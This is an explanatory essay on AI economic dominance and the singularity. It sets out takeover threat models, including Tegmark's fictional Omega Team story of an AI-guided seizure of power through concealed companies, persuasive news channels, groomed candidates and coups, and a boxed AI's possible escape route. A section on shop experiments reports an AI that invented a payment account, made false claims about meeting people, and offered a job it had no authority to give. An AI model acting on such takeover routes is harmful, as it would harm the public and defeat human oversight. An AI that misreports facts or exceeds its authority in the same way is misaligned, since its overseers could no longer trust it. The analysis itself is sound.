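# Whether AI could dominate economic and informational life, and whether humanity would gain from a technological singularity

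## What the claims mean and how they fit together

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) accelerates beyond human control. Some people who take the idea seriously expect abundance, with machines doing all the work and incomes far above today's. Others expect one AI, or the company behind it, to turn an early lead into control of money, key resources, patents and news, leaving everyone else with little of the growth. Both sides usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically valuable work that people do.

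The pessimistic view combines the claim that an AI could come to dominate economic life and the flow of information with the claim that a singularity would leave people no better off. Neither claim follows from the other, because a dominant AI might benefit people, and a world without a dominant AI could still be bad for people with nothing to sell but their labour.

### What a singularity is

The mechanism comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence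 explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was optimistic, and he confined the problem of control to that condition. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

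Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will include creating still more intelligent entities, on ever shorter timescales. He called this a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also expected automation to take over higher and higher jobs until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work, and he borrowed from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler the idea that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. He doubted that a ban would help, because each advance brings such a large competitive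 advantage that whoever abstains merely lets someone else have it first.

Neither man offered a test that economists could use to tell whether a singularity had happened. Growiec and Prettner (2026) supply one in *The Economics of p(doom)*, named after the slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. They define a singularity as a state in which the world economy no longer needs human input to sustain it. Economic growth then rises towards the rate at which the world accumulates compute (the computing capacity available for training and running AI), which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the economy would double every two and a half to four years. Output would still be finite, since they regard infinite output as physically impossible.

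This follows from what limits growth in their model. Leaving aside the general level of technology, the cognitive work available to the economy is hN + ψχK, where N is the population, h its average skill, χK the stock of compute and ψ the efficiency of the software running on it. Firms can keep buying chips, but they cannot expand the supply of skilled people as easily. Once machines can do every task that people do, K grows until the human term is negligible, and output rises in proportion to the machine term alone. If some essential task still requires a person, the sum no longer applies and the human contribution limits output. The economist Pascual Restrepo calls such work bottleneck work.

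Growiec and Prettner count management, politics and military command among the essential tasks. In their model, a full singularity therefore requires people to hand high-level decisions to AI, because slow human judgement would otherwise hold back everything that depends on it. This assumes that human decisions tightly constrain production, which is open to doubt, since a parliament that sets tax rates once a year does not obviously slow down a factory. But if Growiec and Prettner are right, people cannot have both the fastest growth and a lasting say in how things are run.

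### Dominance and gain

An AI could dominate the economy by producing most of the output, owning most of the property or making most of the decisions, and it could easily do one of these without the others. Pension fund managers, for example, decide what happens to billions that belong to other people. Similarly, AI systems might produce nearly everything in a country whose citizens owned every machine. Informational dominance covers both what people see and what persuades them. The first doesn't guarantee the second, since a state broadcaster may fill every screen in the country and convince hardly anyone.

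It also matters who holds the power. An AI might pursue goals of its own that no person gave it. It might act for the people who own or direct it, who would then hold the power. Or many AIs might compete with none in charge, while human institutions still lose control. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, an AI that reliably obeys its owner removes the danger of it acting for itself but gives the owner more power.

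"Gain" is just as ambiguous. It could mean higher average income, higher income for most people, or a lasting say over how things are run. If ten people each earn 100 and one of them starts earning 1,100, average income doubles but the other nine earn no more than before. Even people with comfortable incomes may lack a lasting say if they live on an allowance that another party is free to cancel.

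### How income divides between work and property

Economists divide national income into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to owners. If a bakery has 100 euros a day left after paying for flour and power, and pays 60 of them to its bakers in wages, the labour share is 60 per cent. The other 40 go to whoever owns the ovens and the building, so the capital share is 40 per cent.

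Ovens and bakers are complements. A second oven is useless without somebody to work it, so an owner who keeps buying ovens has to compete for bakers, which raises wages and labour's share of the takings. If the owner can instead buy a machine that turns flour into loaves unattended, the machine and the baker are substitutes, and as machines accumulate, a growing part of the takings goes to their owner. Economists measure the difference by the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for gross complements and above 1 for gross substitutes. Growiec and Prettner point out that when it is below 1, accumulating capital cannot sustain long-run growth without technology that makes workers more productive, but when it is above 1, it can if substitution is easy enough. The substitution that makes explosive growth possible therefore also shrinks labour's share.

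Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. If the bakery's daily 100 euros become 300 and the wage bill goes from 60 to 90, the labour share halves to 30 per cent, but the bakers earn 50 per cent more. If a machine can do exactly what a baker does, however, no owner will pay a baker more than the machine costs, so the most a baker can earn falls as machines get cheaper. Growiec and Prettner expect people to lose this price competition eventually. Whether the bakers end up poor depends on whether they own any of the machines.

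### The pessimistic argument

With these terms in place, the argument for pessimism runs as follows.

1. AI becomes able to do nearly all the valuable work that people do.
2. One AI turns a lead over its rivals into control of key resources and patents.
3. People come to depend on that AI for their income and their information.
4. Whoever holds control has no need to share the proceeds.
5. Therefore humanity does not gain from the singularity.

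The argument has a gap because its premise is "need not share", while its conclusion requires the stronger claim "will not share". In the best of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, which they call cornucopia, an AI makes all the important decisions and could keep everything, but it uses its power for human welfare because its goals match human flourishing. They consider this match, known as alignment, necessary for people to benefit at all once AI is in charge. The pessimist therefore needs a further claim about the motives of the AI or its owners.

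Each premise can also fail while the others hold. One company might pull far ahead even if full automation never arrives. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe how AI could advance quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, while messier work lags. They also warn that in a rapid acceleration, a small lead in technical skill could become a large gap in power between firms or between states. Without full automation, people would keep their jobs and some bargaining power. Vinge thought that if machines never surpassed us, we would still have powerful hardware, and the period would probably look like a golden age.

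People also may not have to depend on the generosity of whoever controls the machines. A household that lives off its own shares in them relies on the law to protect its property. And a controller with no economic need to share may still have to, as long as tax collectors, courts and voters can make it.

The argument can still reach its conclusion without the premise that a single AI wins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to take control of the world, and "singleton" to mean the resulting order, with one decision-making agency at the top. Growiec and Prettner think one AI may come to dominate the rest, because anyone can copy software at no cost onto whatever hardware is available, and small differences in ability compound. But they add in a footnote that a prolonged balance of power between several AIs would also go badly for people.

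AI could come to dominate the economy through competition. A firm that keeps people involved in its decisions is slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, so it loses customers until it removes them too or closes. No AI has to win for this to happen. Wages fall towards the cost of the machines, income goes to whoever owns the compute, and firms and governments that no longer need people have less reason to listen to them. Some writers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for this slow loss of human influence without any seizure of power. Competition would also lower prices, which would benefit people with savings, land or shares but be much less help to those who had only their wages.

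How far "humanity does not gain" is true depends on who becomes dominant. If the owners of AI do, average human income rises sharply even if they share nothing, because the owners are people. The conclusion is then true only of most people's income and their say in decisions. If an AI keeps the proceeds for its own purposes, even average income may not rise.

### Whether a singularity has begun

In July 2026 the heads of two rival companies said that the singularity had begun. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used nearly the same words on a podcast three days later. Shivam gives these dates in *AI singularity explained* and observes that both men appeared to use the word differently from the people who coined it. In a June 2025 essay, Altman had claimed only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process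 in which AI builds its own more capable successors. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told finance officials in Bangkok that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He cited an extreme scenario in which US output grows from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is roughly 9 per cent a year, which is very fast for a rich country but less than half the rate that Growiec and Prettner associate with an economy that can do without people.

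The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in July, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, that none of these executives had defined the term, that employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were hiring again, and that people could still shut the systems off if they wanted to. He blames greed for their failure to do so, which is close to Vinge's point about competition. By the economic definition, Marcus is clearly right that the singularity has not arrived. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that even inside the AI companies, humans still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

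It is harder to tell whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Good imagined. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their rough calculation, published in September 2026, multiplies three numbers, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1. The first number is 1, because algorithms have become more efficient at about the same rate as research effort has grown. The second is about 6.5, the number of points models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability, each time algorithmic efficiency multiplies by 2.7. The third, how much each index point adds to research effort, is unknown, but it would have to be at least 15 per cent for the product to exceed 1.

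The best available guess is that each extra point a model scores raises engineers' productivity by 9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model the company released in February 2025, and the company's engineers now report that Claude makes them about four times as productive. At 15 per cent per point, they would be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the return per point is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

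Newer evidence suggests a stronger loop. METR, the non-profit where Cunningham works, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80 per cent of the speed-up due to help from AI. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the essential stages of training, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the study, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, though none of this shows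 that it is wrong. A doubled pace also doesn't prove that the improvement is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was using more computing power over the same period.

Forecasters have changed their estimates anyway. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think it likely that, unless somebody deliberately slows things down, AI systems will become good enough at research in 2027 for a company to prefer them to the best human team working without AI. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Such a system could design its own successor, as Good had in mind. But it would not necessarily be able to do the work of nurses, plumbers and magistrates, and the economy would still need people until something could.

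## The Omega Team story, in which one AI takes over through business, patents and news

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a fictional story about how one AI could turn a lead over its rivals into control of the world. The story opens his book *Life 3.0*, and the magazine Nautilus published it in 2017 as *The Last Invention of Man*. Tegmark gives enough prices and dates for readers to check the steps.

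### From piecework to a media empire

The Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus. It is still worse than people at many things, but the team has made it unusually good at programming AI systems, hoping to start the intelligence explosion that Good described. They switch it on at nine on a Friday morning. Prometheus is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster, and within an hour it has redesigned itself. By two in the afternoon, the fifth version has far exceeded their benchmarks, and that night they put it to work earning money.

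The team first makes money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn money doing small online jobs such as transcribing recordings or classifying pictures. Prometheus, the team's AI, can do about half the kinds of job on offer. It writes a small, specialized program for each kind, and the team runs these programs on computers rented from Amazon, under thousands of invented names. Every dollar spent on computing brings back more than two, typically about eight hours later, so by reinvesting, the team doubles its money about every eight hours.

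Tegmark doesn't give the opening stake. If it were $1,000, ten doublings would turn it into $1,024,000 in 80 hours. The team earns money a little faster than that, making $1 million on the Sunday alone, two days after starting, which would require an opening stake of nearly $18,000. Doubling at this rate cannot last, because after 37 doublings, or a little over 12 days, $1,000 would grow to more than the world produces in a year. In the story, income levels off at about $1 million a day because the website is running out of suitable jobs and the team cannot take more without attracting attention.

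The Omega Team needs a bigger market, and computer games look best. It estimates that $1 million of computing would produce a game that earns $250 million in a week. A security specialist on the team argues successfully against the idea. Prometheus has no internet connection, and its transcription programs run inside a sealed virtual computer that accepts one audio file, returns one text document and then has its memory erased. A game needs free access to the player's computer, so Prometheus could hide something in it and escape. Films don't carry that risk, so the team starts a media company to sell animated series, and invents small foreign studios to explain where the series come from.

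The first episode of each series is free and the rest cost 49 cents. The company takes in $10 million a day within a month, overtakes Netflix after two months and passes $100 million a day after three. At full price, that is about 200 million paid episodes a day. A tenfold rise in two months means doubling every 18 days, far slower than the earlier rate of every eight hours. Revenue of $100 million a day is about $36 billion a year, which makes the company a media giant but is only about 0.03 per cent of the world economy.

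### Patents, news and the Alliance

The team gets the rest of its economic power from inventions. It refuses to let Prometheus run robotic factories, for fear that it might escape, and hires scientists and engineers at several sites instead. Prometheus writes them research reports, which the team passes off as the work of colleagues elsewhere. Since Prometheus already knows the next steps, progress depends only on how fast people can learn and build. Within two years Prometheus has better computers than anyone else, and the team keeps that technology to itself.

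Companies with no visible connection to one another sell other inventions, including batteries, solar panels, cancer drugs and robots. Over the following years, the robots replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, shops, construction and farming. Proxies file the patents, which avoids the question of whether an AI can legally be an inventor, and lawyers hide the common owner behind a chain of intermediaries.

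Meanwhile the media company has moved into news. Its channels are free and carry no advertising, and because the team is willing to lose money on them, they can afford more reporters than anyone else. In a divided country the team runs a channel for each side, ostensibly under different owners. Until about two years after Prometheus was switched on, the team uses the channels only to win trust. Competitors can't make a profit against a better-funded rival that charges nothing, and many sell their businesses, usually to the team.

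The channels then begin to persuade viewers by playing down old national quarrels and emphasizing the danger of nuclear war. Free online courses lead viewers from one video to the next, each chosen to shift their opinions a little further. Tegmark assumes that an AI can persuade people on this scale. Support grows for seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, military cuts, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Most of these weaken governments, while democracy helps the team because Prometheus selects and grooms the candidates.

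Finally, the companies pool their charitable work in a Humanitarian Alliance. Its budget outgrows those of all governments combined, and it provides better schools and services than they do. Many people feel more loyal to the Alliance than to their own state. The team arranges coups and uprisings that remove the few rulers who resist, and a single power then runs the planet.

### Who gains, and on what terms

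The Omega Team chooses Prometheus's aims, keeps it confined and decides which of its plans to carry out. Prometheus never seizes anything for itself, but the team depends on it for advice about whom to bribe, what to build and which politicians to flatter, and can't fully understand the programs it writes. Because nobody can properly check its plans, Prometheus has a good deal of power even though it can only send messages.

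Most people in the story become richer. The team puts laid-off workers into community projects, and polls show that most voters think their lives are improving. According to Nautilus, the poorest half of humanity earned about 4 per cent of world income before Prometheus, so doubling their income would take only another 4 per cent. If the team's companies made profits equal to 20 per cent of world income, this would cost them a fifth of those profits.

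In the story, one AI dominates the economy while both average income and most people's income rise, so dominance need not leave people with nothing. But this happens only because Tegmark makes the team idealistic. The chief executive picked its members partly for their commitment to helping humanity.

The takeover leaves ordinary people without a lasting say. The team's companies mostly stay off the stock market, so share prices fall as they beat their listed competitors, and ordinary people lose pension savings that could have given them an income by right. The campaign for a universal basic income, a tax-funded payment to everyone, collapses because the Alliance seems to provide the same thing. Voters could have defended a legal right to a basic income, but they have no such claim on the Alliance. If it stopped paying, they would face weak governments, a job market full of robots and elections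 in which Prometheus had picked the winning candidates.

The team also has less reason to be generous once it has won, because sharing then gains it nothing it doesn't already have. Before then, sharing wins votes and makes friends in places where the new companies have put people out of work. A greedier group could follow the same plan, be just as generous until the last election that mattered, and then stop.

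### Why a lead might become decisive

Tegmark's plot depends on an argument that Bostrom made three years earlier, in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014) summarizes it in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for an online reading group. A project gains a decisive strategic advantage if the gap between its abilities and everyone else's becomes large enough. The gap depends on how fast AI improves, how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulate or confiscate the winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

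How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast the systems improve. Suppose one project is three months ahead of another on the same path. If their systems' ability doubles every year, the leader's systems are 19 per cent more capable. If it doubles every month, they are eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. When improvement is that fast, a second project can begin its own takeoff before the first has finished and still be too far behind to catch up.

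Domination is hard to achieve, however. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what it takes depends on the opponents, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for conquest today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from attack. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads has no decisive strategic advantage if another country can retaliate.

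A leader who could take over might choose not to. After the Second World War, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it proposed an international authority to control the technology. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how the plan collapsed once Stalin saw that America's allies could easily outvote his own. The United States didn't use its monopoly to force him to accept. Bostrom thinks an AI in that position would be more likely than a human group to form a singleton. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last wouldn't share that reluctance. It also wouldn't have to manage disagreements within a government.

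Growiec and Prettner also expect one AI to dominate, since software can be copied freely and small leads compound. They think any takeover would be irreversible, because AI abilities would keep growing faster than human ones.

But easy copying also helps thieves. Larks, a participant in Grace's reading group, observed that a country that wants to break away from a shared nuclear programme must build reactors and obtain fissile material, while one that wants its own AI might only have to steal some thumb drives. Copying therefore favours a single winner only if the winner can keep its software secret or its rivals lack the hardware to run it.

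Tegmark gives further reasons to expect that a single AI will end up in control. If rival groups each control a superintelligent system, any group that believes its own is stronger will be tempted to strike first. Human societies have also coordinated over increasingly large distances, and he expects this trend to continue.

### Why leads usually fail to become decisive

The economist Robin Hanson had argued for years with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether one system could race ahead of the world in this way, an event they called "foom". In his review of Tegmark's book, *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*, he objects that the story assumes its conclusion. Prometheus becomes superhuman at its main task in about five hours, and nobody else is close to matching it. Hanson replies that technology has mostly advanced gradually and teams have usually had only modest leads. Even if a team would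 stay ahead by growing fast enough, that is little evidence about whether any team will. He also finds nothing in similar systems to suggest that many AIs would turn into one.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what makes a system capable. If there is a simple general method for becoming more intelligent, the first team to find it might get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson doubted that such a method exists. Grace quotes him saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. In his view, most of the work was getting many details right. A team might keep one great insight secret, but it would struggle to discover thousands of small improvements before others found or copied them.

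The language models built since then provide some support for each side. One general training method produces systems that can write software, translate and pass law exams, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. But the method takes enormous amounts of data and hardware, whereas the team in Tegmark's story needs one room of computers and a weekend.

In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. It would then match a $10 trillion economy, which he conceded was still only a modest fraction of world output. If it became only 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A company with a $100 billion budget could match the same $10 trillion economy by becoming 100 times as productive.

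Another participant replied that a project need not outproduce everyone, because it could instead steal or concentrate on defeating armies. Christiano thought a firm rich enough to dominate the economy was more likely to have governments confiscate its property than to plunder others successfully. Tegmark's Omega Team guards against this by hiding what it owns and cultivating politicians from the beginning. Bostrom thinks governments might miss a small secret project, but a large one would be easy to monitor. The Omega Team soon has computer centres all over the world, so the story depends on officials not asking what they are for.

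New technology also tends to spread because a company that invents a better machine can usually earn more by selling it to thousands of customers than by being the only one to use it. Grace suggests that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it to themselves to seize power, even though writing might have looked well suited to that. If a developer sells its AI to everyone, the AI may do most of the world's work while different customers use it for different ends. No single agent then has a decisive strategic advantage, however capable the AI is.

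The Omega Team makes its first million dollars in days because online jobs need no factories, but every later step takes longer. Better hardware takes two years to build, even though Prometheus already knows how to make it, and robots replace workers gradually. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), argues that such physical limits give rivals time to catch up. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and having it did not give the United States control of the world.

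Markets also fill up. Mechanical Turk is a small market, and even entertainment is limited by the hours viewers have in the evening. Across the whole economy, the team can't sell people more than they can afford. Replacing workers with robots lowers costs but also removes customers' wages, so a team that wants to keep selling to the public has to keep providing people with income, through community jobs or some other means. If its companies mainly supplied one another, the team could stop relying on the public, but it would then have one less reason to share its wealth.

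Wu adds that developing a means of defence is usually quicker than developing the ability to rule everyone, so an AI that can't win may still be able to stop another from winning. Wu thinks people would be safer in such a stalemate, since some AIs might block a competitor's attempt to exterminate humanity so that the competitor wouldn't benefit. This is at best a reason to expect people to survive, because an AI that kept them alive as an obstacle to its enemies would have no reason to pay them well or consult them. Growiec and Prettner, as noted earlier, expect a prolonged balance between AIs to go badly for people.

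### Whether a slower transition could still produce a winner

These objections are strong against a takeover that begins over a single weekend, but the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that they are weaker against a longer one. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still gives at least a 30 per cent chance that one project or AI will be able to take over the world, whether or not it chooses to.

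Kokotajlo begins his case with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He claims that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier, with odds of about nine to one. It never had the chance, because its real opponents were nearly as advanced. But if history now runs 10 times as fast, 30 years of progress takes three years, and at 100 times the speed it takes less than four months.

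A project can build such a lead by using other people's published discoveries and keeping its own secret, even if the rest of the world combined discovers more. Imagine a leader that makes 12 discoveries a year and nine rivals that make 10 each. The rivals publish half of theirs and the leader publishes none. Each year the leader can use its own 12 and the 45 that its rivals publish, or 57 in all. Each rival can use those 45 and the 5 it has kept secret, or 50 in all. After ten years the leader has 570 discoveries to use and each rival has 500. A rival would need about 17 months to reach the leader's current total, although the rivals together have made more than seven times as many discoveries as the leader. If discoveries also speed up research, as Kokotajlo expects, the gap grows faster.

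This works only while the rivals keep secrets from one another. If all nine shared everything and shut out the leader, they would have 90 discoveries a year to the leader's 12. Kokotajlo thinks such coalitions would be hard to form, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also notes that a successful coalition would amount to another project, which might have the decisive lead. His prediction that somebody could win would still hold, but a coalition of companies or countries that must agree before they act is less likely to cut everyone else off than one company with one chief executive.

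The story's other weak point is its reliance on secrecy. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that a company can keep secrets more easily than a country, and that leaks need not become 10 or 100 times more frequent just because research speeds up that much. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still took four more years to build a bomb. He also argues that a leading company need not reveal its best work to raise money, because investors and parent companies already tolerate years of losses. His example was DeepMind, which was then losing its parent company about $1 billion a year.

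In Kokotajlo's scenario, the top companies "go quiet" as research accelerates, and spying, sales and leaks cut the leader's lead from a year to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach 30 years only if the transition were near the fast end of his range.

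The comparison also equates knowledge with equipment. The navy of 1860 had ships, but a company with four months' worth of secret designs would have only the designs until somebody built the factories. The analogy holds if AI speeds up mining and construction as much as it speeds up research, but those are the slowest parts of Tegmark's story.

An AI could get around this by using other people's equipment. Grace's reading group debated the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards each. Sceptics pointed out that disease had killed many defenders and that local rebels had fought for the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find local allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which it advised one of them and ended up in charge. Similarly, Prometheus never needs an army because it can work through people.

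### How long leads last now

The research institute Epoch AI tracks which model leads on the capabilities index that Cunningham and colleagues used. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasts about seven weeks.

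These figures count models, however, and a company can overtake itself. Among the generally available models in Epoch AI's table, one from OpenAI has the highest score at almost every date between August 2025 and June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro interrupted the run for about three weeks, from 18 November to 11 December 2025. The company at the top changed less often than the median stay of seven weeks suggests, but its margin was small. In June 2026 several developers had models close behind:

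| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |

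The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The gap between countries is larger. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, meaning its developer publishes the parameters and others can run it without permission. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in their institute's previous estimate. A company that refused to share its AI would therefore have had only a few months before anyone with enough hardware could run something comparable.

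Whether a lead of a few months would be enough depends on the speed of progress. Christiano's 10,000-fold jump is a little more than 13 doublings. To be that far ahead of its nearest rival, a team with a three-month lead would have to double its productivity about once a week, and one with a seven-week lead would have to do so every four days. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is far short of either rate. Kokotajlo's test is easier to pass. If progress were 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, the average American lead over China would equal nearly 60 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace, but if it were 10 times as fast, the lead would equal only six.

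The index can't rule out a hidden lead, because it scores only models that outsiders can test. If a company kept its best system for its own research, as the Omega Team does, its published scores could stay level with everyone else's while the real gap widened. To detect this, outsiders would need the sort of internal data that METR saw at Anthropic from every leading developer.

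## AI systems that run a shop

The takeover in Tegmark's story begins with an AI that earns a lot of money from online piecework. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems, have been running more modest experiments in which they give an AI some cash and a shop and see whether it makes a profit. To take over through commerce, an AI acting for itself would have to earn more than it costs to run and keep the money. The shops mainly test whether an AI can earn enough, because people hold the money in all of them.

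### The shop in Anthropic's office

The first shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. For about a month in spring 2025, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the first report on the experiment, appeared that June. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

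The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for cans of Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came from buying a large batch of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

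Claudius also made stranger errors. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. One night it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not fully explain the episode. It suspected that the discounts came from Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too ready to agree to customers' requests.

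In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools, which let it see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Much of the improvement came from requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. It still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

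Anthropic also installed a second AI, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Both AIs ran on the same model, so Cash shared many of the first AI's blind spots.

People still had to step in. The two AIs were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius offered another employee a job guarding the fridge for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It also announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the organizers had to take back control. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for purchases, so that a person would check each one.

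When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters set out to break it. Futurism reported that the AI started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, among other things. Fewer people would probably try to cheat the vending machine in an ordinary office. But the weakness matters more as an AI handles more money, because large sums would attract fraudsters far more determined than office colleagues.

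### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs had already built a simulated version. Its founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), designed *Vending-Bench* to test whether AI agents could stay coherent over a long period. Each task in running a vending machine is simple, but they found that the agents often performed worse as the simulation went on. They also warned that an AI able to acquire capital and manage resources could use those abilities for harm.

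In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' test, an AI starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays daily fees. Some suppliers cheat or fail to deliver, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over several runs. On the September 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. On 24 September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the model it replaced.

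Turning $500 into $15,515 takes about five doublings, or one every 74 days, whereas Tegmark's team doubled its money about every eight hours. A single machine can sell only so much, so even this pace would not continue. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the test, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. The best AI gets about a quarter of that. *The estimate comes from Andon Labs, so the comparison is only as good as its guess about what skilled people would do.*

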